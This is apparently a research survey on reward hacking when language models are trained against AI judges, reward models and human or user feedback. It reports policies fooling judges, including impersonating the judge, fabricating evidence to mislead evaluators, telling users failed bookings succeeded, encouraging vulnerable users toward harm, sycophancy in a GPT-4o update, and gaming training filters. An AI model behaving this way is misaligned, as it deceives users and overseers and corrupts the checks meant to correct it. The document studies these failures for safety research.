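Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. Acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five seeds, with no change in accuracy, but did not rise in the other two. With a reward based on Qwen3-4B's independent answers, acceptance did not rise in any of the three seeds Zhou tried, including two where it had risen before. Part of this improvement may come from extra computation, since Qwen could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, while the ordinary Gemma judge was limited to 256.

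### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang used frozen judges separate from the policy, so they can be compared. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions. They wrote out their reasoning, and their wrong answers came from their small size, not from a restricted format. Each judge answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct, without writing any reasoning. The reward depended on how much more probable "yes" was than "no". Wang trained the policies with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, without a KL penalty, using two to four seeds per pair.

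Judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept at the start. To put them on a common scale, Wang calculated a *fooled fraction*:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training. An h of 0 means the judge is no easier to fool than it was before training, and an h of 1 means it accepts every wrong answer. For example, the 3B Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers at first and about 86% later, so h was (0.86 − 0.265) / 0.735, or about 0.81. The *onset* is the first step at which h stays at or above 0.3 for two consecutive five-step windows (Wang also reports a threshold of 0.5). The *plateau* is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

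| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC before training | Onset (step) | Plateau | Held-out accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 17 | 0.97 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
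| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 34 | 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 18 | 0.98 | 0.61 → 0.47 |

The judge's acceptance of held-out answers rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang logged it, but average accuracy did not rise by more than 0.04 in any pair. The standard error is about 0.035 with 200 test problems, so small gains are possible, but the curves do not show the clear initial improvement that Gao and colleagues saw with reward models.

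Wang then trained both policies with the answer key as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the 1.5B policy gained 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so its failure to improve under the judges was due to the judges. The 0.5B policy gained 0.022 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.059), so it may have been unable to learn much from this short training whatever the reward. That does not explain its losses under the weakest judges, where it fell below 0.10, because with the key as its reward it ended at 0.32, close to where it began.

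Accuracy on the training problems looked better. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, and for the 0.5B policy under the 7B judge it doubled from 0.23 to 0.47. During training, policies sample each token at random according to its probability. When Wang instead had this policy choose the most probable token each time, its accuracy had risen by only 0.026 at step 50, compared with 0.147 for sampled answers. Training had mostly made the policy give its most likely answer more consistently. The same happened early in training when the answer key was the reward, so a developer who tracks only accuracy on sampled answers can mistake this consistency for learning, whether the reward signal is good or bad.

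### What the accepted wrong answers look like

In the solution that ended in 31 instead of 41, the 1.5B policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added the numbers incorrectly. The 7B judge, the strongest in the study, gave the solution 0.82 out of 1.

This answer is typical in that it contains no trick. Claude Opus 5.5, the AI model that ran the study's computations under Wang's direction, sorted 220 accepted answers that were wrong according to the answer key. In 127 of them, the first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step. Another 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and in 28 a quantity in the problem was misread. For every judge in this sample, the wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than the ones it rejected. After training, the accepted wrong answers from Zhou's Qwen policies were also shorter, but the Gemma policy's outputs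 grew longer when it began to fool its judge.

Even before training, the policy wrote short, fluent, wrong solutions and the judges accepted some of them, so no new exploit was needed. A filter for suspicious phrases or formatting would have caught few of these answers.

### Larger models and tasks without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues tested a much stronger policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition mathematics. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below 67% and soon passed it. Unlike with Wang's small policies, training against the judge improved its accuracy, which peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for training on the answer key. Accuracy then fell as the reward continued to rise.

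The exploits were also cruder than those in Wang's study. The policy claimed that problems were flawed and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of its outputs 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A stronger policy can evidently find exploits that are easy for a human to spot, so it makes sense to check for these as well as the subtle errors Wang's study found.

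For medical and scientific questions, developers often give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each prompt, and reward the policy for the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o-mini and the stronger gpt-oss-120b as judges for training Qwen2.5-7B, using a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of both.

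Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

This share can rise because the policy runs out of genuine improvements, so it doesn't prove that quality fell. But on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended.

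Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions throughout training. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it covered the right topic but not the required claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes of these kinds. As in Wang's runs, training mostly made the judges' initial errors more frequent.

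The panel's preference for the policy trained with the better judge, gpt-oss-120b, depended on the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred that policy to the untrained model on 86% of medical prompts, but without it, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained policy's answers became longer and contained more false claims. When the judge and the reference share a rubric, their agreement on its criteria can show how well the judge applies the rubric, but not whether the rubric describes a good answer. A tester therefore needs a second reference that grades without the rubric.

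Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Rubric Dropout*, using the same weak judge, a different policy (Qwen3-8B) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. On medical questions, the reference score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the weak judge's score climbed to 72%. On scientific questions, the reference score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A constant bias in the reference score could not cause these declines, but errors that change with the policy could.

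These results agree with what Liu and colleagues found for non-reasoning judges on open-ended tasks. The failure of AI judges therefore also occurs outside mathematics, although the evidence there depends on other AI models.

### Does judge quality or the gap to the policy set the pace?

One view is that a judge fails quickly when it is weak compared with the policy. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". The other view is that the judge's own ability to tell right from wrong matters most, however strong the policy is. If the first view is right, the same judge becomes less safe with each new generation of policies, and a test with a small policy is too optimistic, whereas under the second view a good result could carry over to stronger policies.

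Kenton and colleagues found that a weakened judge failed faster. This doesn't distinguish the two views, because they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and shortening its responses, which lowered its quality and widened the gap at the same time.

Wang tried to separate the effect of a judge's strength from that of its lead over the policy by comparing pairs in which the weaker judge had the larger lead. The 3B Qwen judge has 6.3 times as many parameters as its 0.5B policy, while the 7B judge has 4.9 times as many as its 1.5B policy. The 3B judge also has the larger lead on a measure based on the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy. If the size of the lead determined how long a judge held up, the 3B judge should have held up at least as long as the 7B judge. Instead, its policy reached the 0.3 threshold 2.6 times sooner and the 0.5 threshold 3.5 times sooner, and the plateau was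 twice as high. A second comparison, between the 1.5B and 3B judges, was consistent with this result.

Across all 12 pairs, a higher AUC went with a lower plateau (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The judge's lead had a weaker correlation with the plateau (−0.30), which could be zero, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero. Neither AUC nor the lead was clearly correlated with the onset. Because the pairs share judges and policies, these intervals understate the uncertainty.

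The larger problem is that almost all of Wang's judges were at least as large as their policies, while the gap view is mainly about weaker judges. The only smaller judge, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 58.5% of the problems, about as many as the 1.5B policy (61%), and failed at about the same step as the 1.5B Qwen judge. It also came from a different model family, so this comparison is weak evidence.

Two studies test the effect of policy size more directly by keeping the judge fixed, and neither shows larger policies doing more damage to the same judge. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, including the original, the share of wrongly credited criteria began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. In Yang and colleagues' runs without their remedy, the average reference score on scientific questions over the last 200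 steps was below its peak by 16 points for the 1.7B policy, 22 for the 4B and 17 for the 8B. Wang cites an unpublished study by Raychev and colleagues (2025) that varied the size of both the policy and the judge on creative writing and found that the judge's size mattered more.

This favours judge quality within the range tested, but a judge's quality also depends on the policy it is judging. Wang measured AUC on each policy's own answers, and all four judges that worked with both policies had a lower AUC for the larger one. The 1.5B judge's AUC, for example, fell from 0.74 to 0.68. As policies improve, their remaining mistakes probably become harder to recognize, so a widening gap could cause harm by lowering the judge's quality. In that case, the two views would describe the same process, and developers would need to measure AUC again for each new policy.

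Judges with similar AUCs can differ in how far training fools them as well as how soon. The Llama and OLMo-2 judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had almost the same AUC (0.84 and 0.83), but their plateaus were 0.67 and 0.85. Wang notes Huang and colleagues' finding that more accurate mathematical verifiers can still be exploited, especially after fine-tuning, so the link with AUC may hold only for judges used without further training.

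Wang looked for a better predictor among eight measurements that need no reinforcement learning. The best on the first eight pairs was the slope relating the judge's raw score to the probability that an answer is correct. Its rank correlation with the plateau was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the prediction formula and tested it on three new judges, keeping the results hidden until the runs were complete. The slope put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order, while AUC got all three right and had about half the average error (0.095 against 0.188). A random guess would order three judges perfectly one time in six, so the test can't show that AUC is the better predictor, but it does show how easily a measure chosen from eight candidates on eight data points can look better than it is. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) found a better way to predict which loopholes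 a policy would exploit than using the judge's static accuracy.

Deciding between the two views would require training policies against one fixed judge. The policies would all come from the same model family and range from clearly weaker to clearly stronger than the judge. Wang's next steps include using a judge that is smaller than its policy and from the same family, and adding a second task.

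## What happens when models are trained on human approval

Like AI judges, people who grade answers in a hurry tend to accept wrong answers that read well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports the first controlled experiment on how a standard RLHF procedure affects such graders. People judged a policy's outputs from before and after training, on tasks with known answers.

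### Correctness, human verdicts and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish between an output's true correctness, the verdict of a person with limited time, and the reward used in training. Having people judge every output of a training run would cost too much, so developers train on an automatic imitation of human judgment. The researchers hypothesized that the imitation inherits people's weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit it will also fool people. The people in the experiment never supplied the reward, so if they made more mistakes after training, the tricks the policy learned from the automatic reward must also have worked on them.

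One task was reading comprehension, using questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of roughly 3,700 words. The researchers kept two options per question, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. The other task was programming, with problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's unit tests, 34 on average.

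Wen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as the reading policy and DeepSeek-Coder-7B as the programming policy. They fine-tuned each on examples and then trained it with PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models. One was a task-specific model trained on people's ratings of answers and arguments for this kind of question. The other was a general model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users pick the better of two chatbot responses.

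There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had often relied on simple unit tests they wrote themselves, averaging 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed the two easiest APPS tests for the problem, and 0 to all others. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and people's verdicts.

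The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programming evaluators were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. All evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct, and only ratings of 75% or 100% counted as approval. They earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

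### More approval, more mistakes

In all three settings, people approved more of the outputs after training, although correctness hardly rose:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Evaluators' false-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

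Under the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two options per question.

The error rates also show that the evaluators' verdicts carried little information even before training. When half of all answers are correct, discrimination equals one minus twice the error rate. Under the general reward, close to half of the answers were correct both before and after training, so the evaluators' discrimination fell from about 0.18 to 0.04. The programming evaluators are a better example of a useful signal that deteriorated, since they judged 69% of programs correctly before training and 54% after.

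Wen and colleagues checked whether the evaluators had become careless. The reading evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the policy. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the reading evaluators in the two settings and for 90% of the programming evaluators, so a few gullible people can't explain the result either. With only ten programming evaluators, however, the last result is barely significant (p = 0.049).

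As a control, the researchers trained policies with true correctness as the reward and had people judge outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had in training on human approval, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the larger increase. The comparison is weaker for the reading task because the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the policy wasn't trained to argue better. Evaluators often found its arguments unconvincing and answered "not sure", which counted as a rejection.

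### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The starting policy already made up evidence for its answers to reading questions, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the made-up evidence was more plausible. In one answer about open-access journals, the trained policy invented quotations with precise figures for the economic benefit to several countries, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained policy also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option. Its arguments stayed consistent, whereas the starting policy sometimes defended one option and then the other. Its false inferences about cause and effect were also harder to spot.

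Wrong programs from the starting policy typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the trained policy could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had trouble following the logic and relied more on their tests. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting policy's, but the evaluator caught only the starting policy's mistake. The trained policy also made fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

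Earlier researchers had trained a model to mislead deliberately by writing faulty code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. To detect that code, they built a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. An improved version of this probe still worked well on that model, but it did little better than guessing on the programs in this experiment.

### How far the result reaches

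Three minutes is too short to read 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show what experts with enough time would have accepted. The limit is reasonable for imitating hurried raters, and Wen and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena users may spend only a minute on a comparison. The policies were also small and are now old. A stronger policy could earn more of its reward by being right, as the one in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did at first, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to find.

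The false-positive rate covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't distort the comparison. Each reading question has two options, so the policy chose the same wrong answer both times, and only a change in its argument can explain the increase. In programming, a wrong program may fail every test or just one, so some of the increase could come from programs that were closer to working. About 100 questions per task met the condition, which gives each increase a margin of error of roughly 13 points.

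The programming reward also makes the outcome less surprising. Training on the two easiest tests teaches a policy to pass easy tests, which are the kind the evaluators wrote. A developer who already had 34 tests per problem would use all of them. The experiment shows what can happen when people check programs as superficially as the reward does, but not that a policy discovered people's weaknesses by itself.

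The most serious criticism concerns the reading task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models were not given the passage. They received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy received only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o compared the truncated and full passages and judged that 86% to 88% of the truncated ones contained too little information to answer the question. The policies that Chandna and colleagues trained with the original code chose the same letter about 98% of the time. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

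The original researchers consider the reward models' flaws part of the design, because people with little time can't check a long passage either. They add that training software commonly cuts off long inputs and that they never prompted or rewarded the policy to deceive. These points justify a reward model that has too little information, but they don't explain why the policy should be unable to read the passage. The paper mentioned neither restriction and described the procedure as standard RLHF.

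Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward experiment, giving both models the full passages. They also switched to Llama-3.1-8B, had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as it had with the original code. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but this last run doesn't support that, because accuracy didn't fall even though the text was still missing.

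The replication by Chandna and colleagues also doesn't show that people would have made fewer mistakes, because it didn't rerun the human study and tested only one of the three settings. Wen and colleagues reported that accuracy stayed flat while human approval rose. Some improvement in accuracy must have been possible in their set-up, since accuracy rose when correctness was the reward, presumably with the same cut passages.

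The human measurements are therefore still valid, but they support a narrower claim than the title suggests. When the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the policy often can't either, training produces wrong answers that convince hurried people. The experiment doesn't reliably estimate how often this happens in a well-built RLHF pipeline. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but expect that the reported effects are too large. AI assistance might protect evaluators, but Wen and colleagues note that most studies of it have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

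### Ratings given before the consequences are known

Someone who asks for advice usually rates it before finding out whether it was any good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied this with a simulated shop. A policy advised a customer on three products, and only the policy could see a table of their prices and features. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and decided what to buy and which of two conversations it preferred. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

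When Llama-2-7B was trained on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, meaning that customers would have been better off on average buying nothing. In one conversation, the policy claimed that two of the three products had the 8K resolution the customer required, but none did. Satisfaction and utility also diverged when Llama-3-8B gave advice on restaurants and courses. Utility rose when the simulated customers learned the outcome of the purchase before giving a rating, which suggests that the timing of the rating caused the divergence.

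*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result from another marketplace experiment. RLHF raised the share of responses with the top rating to more than 80%, but it also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). Either training run would have looked like a success if satisfaction had been the only measure.

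### Training on feedback from users

Companies can also train models on their customers' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, which cost nothing and arrive continuously. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (Carroll is also one of the critics of the reading experiment.) In each round, language models playing users talked to the latest policy and gave positive or negative feedback. The researchers then trained the policy on that feedback with KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each response.

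The starting policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had undergone safety training and behaved almost entirely well, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In conversations modeled on therapy, the policy encouraged users to act on their wish to use drugs, steal or become violent. Users of a booking tool couldn't see when it failed and reacted badly to hearing about the error, so the policy told them that the booking had succeeded. It also agreed with extreme political opinions and left out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways.

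Not every real user would reward such behavior, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of users rewarding it. Background information described these vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and gave the rest appropriate advice. The result didn't depend on describing the vulnerable users as gullible, as long as something in the conversation distinguished them.

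Averages are a poor way to detect this. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a developer reads 50 random conversations, there is a 36% chance that none of them involves a vulnerable user. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change, even when every user in training had rewarded harmful behavior. With 2% vulnerable users, the scores matched those of the starting policy.

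Two safeguards had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to each round, up to 75% of the total in some runs, reduced the harm only a little but improved the benchmark scores, so the policy looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

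The main limitation of these experiments is that language models simulated the users. Williams and colleagues find the feedback plausible for at least a minority of real users, but don't claim that it represents them in every setting. Some weaknesses, such as not seeing that a booking has failed, affect all users equally. In the experiment on risky behavior, the simulated users had good experiences after taking harmful actions, which the researchers call unrealistic. The targeting result also doesn't carry over directly to paid raters, because a policy normally has no information about the rater who will grade it and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

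There is some evidence from real users, though the exploits were milder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of three versions of a chatbot, each on at least a million prompts. Training on a prediction of whether users would react with "Love" increased these reactions, but the most strongly optimized version began to end conversations unnecessarily. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, reports two exploits from training on interactions with its users. Its pipeline at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The model also learned to put off risky edits, which might have received a negative reward, by asking clarifying questions.

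### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a rollback that took about 24 hours.

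OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the many signals OpenAI combines in training. The update also included changes to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. The post-mortem doesn't compare the model with a version trained without the thumbs data, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

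Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's tests of skills and behavior, but none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. The small group of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI decided these impressions did not outweigh the good test results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

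The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI says the measures it uses in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training on thumbs ratings should improve those ratings whether or not the answers get better. The other two measures also depend on how users respond at the time, so they could share the same bias. Of the checks OpenAI describes, only the expert testers' impressions indicated a problem, and they had not been part of the reward.

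OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behavior problems, even when A/B tests look good. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that a general sycophancy benchmark won't be enough. The problem appeared in conversations like those their policies had trained on, so a test needs to include such conversations and report results separately for the users most likely to reward bad advice.

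## Cheaper tests before a full training run

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2025) calls a full training run the gold standard for judging a reward model, but too expensive for routine use. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025), each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, while scoring a reward model with 8 billion parameters on the benchmark took about 8 minutes. A developer with twenty candidate signals will want to reject most of them without a training run, which makes sense only if the cheaper tests predict the results of training.

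### Benchmarks of reward models

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most have one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

Malik and colleagues first had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter policy, on seven other benchmarks. The results had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 scores. They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models and tested it on nine tasks, where it had started at 54.1. (The two right-hand columns cover different tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.)

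| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's own lineage, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 poor ones from the same lineage | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 from the same lineage, trained only on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

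A very low score did predict a poor policy, but among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point difference on the benchmark had no visible effect after PPO. The reward model with the highest benchmark score also gave the best result under best-of-16, yet PPO against it left the policy at 54.5, barely above its starting point. A weaker KL penalty didn't close this gap. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model, so even a closely related reward model can be a bad match for the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's lineage instead of downloading the finished model.

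These runs are weak evidence about overoptimization because each PPO figure comes from the best checkpoint across several training settings, which hides any later decline. Two reward models in the first row could have the same result even if the policy trained against one collapsed soon after its peak and the policy trained against the other kept its gains.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy can differ considerably in how policies overoptimize against them. Accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with the resulting policy's performance. For developers who build their own test set on a fixed budget, the paper recommends collecting more responses per prompt before adding prompts.

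Correlations are lower still for reward models meant to reflect individual users' tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks, and even the best one's rankings of reward models have a correlation of only 0.26 with rankings by best-of-n results and 0.37 with rankings by PPO results. All the reported rank correlations are odd multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six reward models were compared, so they are probably very noisy.

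An average score can also hide the errors that matter. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies whose task success rose during training while one specific failure became more common. The visual reward model was weak on the cases that training made more common, but its evaluation had hidden this weakness. The search for a good static predictor is no further along for AI judges, since Wang's blind test of two candidates was inconclusive.

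### Designing a benchmark to predict overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which benchmark designs would do better. They used 14 public reward models, 500 mathematics problems and best-of-n with n up to 1,024. For each reward model, they fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the reference score, f, and to the signal's own score, g. They then defined the degree of overoptimization as

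γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence, and both integrals run from zero to the strongest pressure tested. With the invented curves f = x(1 − 0.2x) and g = x(1 − 0.1x), γ is 0.24 at n = 1,024. The reference score in this example is still rising at that point, so γ measures how far the two curves have separated, not whether quality has fallen. It also has a weakness carried over from the work of Gao and colleagues, who found no satisfactory formula for the signal's own score.

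Still, γ predicted the results of PPO fairly well (r² above 0.7), whereas existing benchmarks did so poorly. The researchers then tried 16 ways of building a cheap benchmark that would predict γ:

- Pairing a human-written correct solution with a wrong one from a GPT-4 model without RLHF, as the mathematics part of the original RewardBench does, was almost useless (r² of at most 0.03). The human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could tell the two apart without checking any mathematics.
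- Comparing three correct and three wrong solutions from a variety of models worked far better, with an r² of 0.94 for one policy and 0.84 for the other. This design counted a success only if every correct solution outscored every wrong one.

However, the design that best predicts γ isn't the best predictor of PPO results. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another had 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues think the strict count suits best-of-n, whereas PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on a perfect ranking. They therefore recommend using γ to check a benchmark but warn against making it the goal.

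### Best-of-n as a stand-in for training

If the reference score falls as n grows, the policy can already produce bad outputs that the signal scores above better ones, and training can find those bad outputs too.

Best-of-n can require a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues needed over 500,000 outputs per policy, several times as many as a small GRPO run generates. But the same outputs can be used to test every signal, so testing more signals doesn't require generating more outputs. Halder and Pehlevan (2026) derive an optimal n for an imperfect judge in a simplified mathematical model, which is a further reason to test several values of n and not just the largest.

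A good best-of-n result can be misleading. The Llama-based reward models above were the best of the 17 at choosing among finished responses but among the worst at improving the policy through PPO. Best-of-n also misses what the starting policy hardly ever writes. In one set of 174,760 responses from a small Qwen policy, only 19 consisted of a known trick for fooling judges, such as a lone "{" in place of a solution. If such tricks are spread evenly over the prompts, a pool of 16 responses would contain one for about 1 prompt in 600, and a pool of 1,024 would contain one for about 1 prompt in 10.

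Researchers have also used best-of-n selection to study *debate*, in which models argue over an answer before a judge decides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes that earlier work on debate with best-of-n had promising results, while an earlier attempt to train debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate. The paper then reports the first success with training. The contrast between the earlier studies shows that best-of-n results need confirming, but it doesn't show that they were wrong, because the studies used different models.

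*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) proposes a check that requires no optimization. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a strong policy with a weak judge, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge verified the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A developer can measure both before training. However, five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the answers had not been optimized against the judge.

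Rewriting a prompt is another way to apply pressure without training. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a language model that repeatedly rewrote an AI judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. At one point it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge returned text without ratings, and the evaluation software filled in 3 out of 5 for every rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the software kept the placeholder as the best version so far. This is a field report from one engineer's systems, with test suites of 9 to 100 cases, but such a fault would also ruin a training run and takes almost no effort to find. Wahi also plants *canary cases*, which no system can pass legitimately, so a perfect score reveals cheating.

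### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

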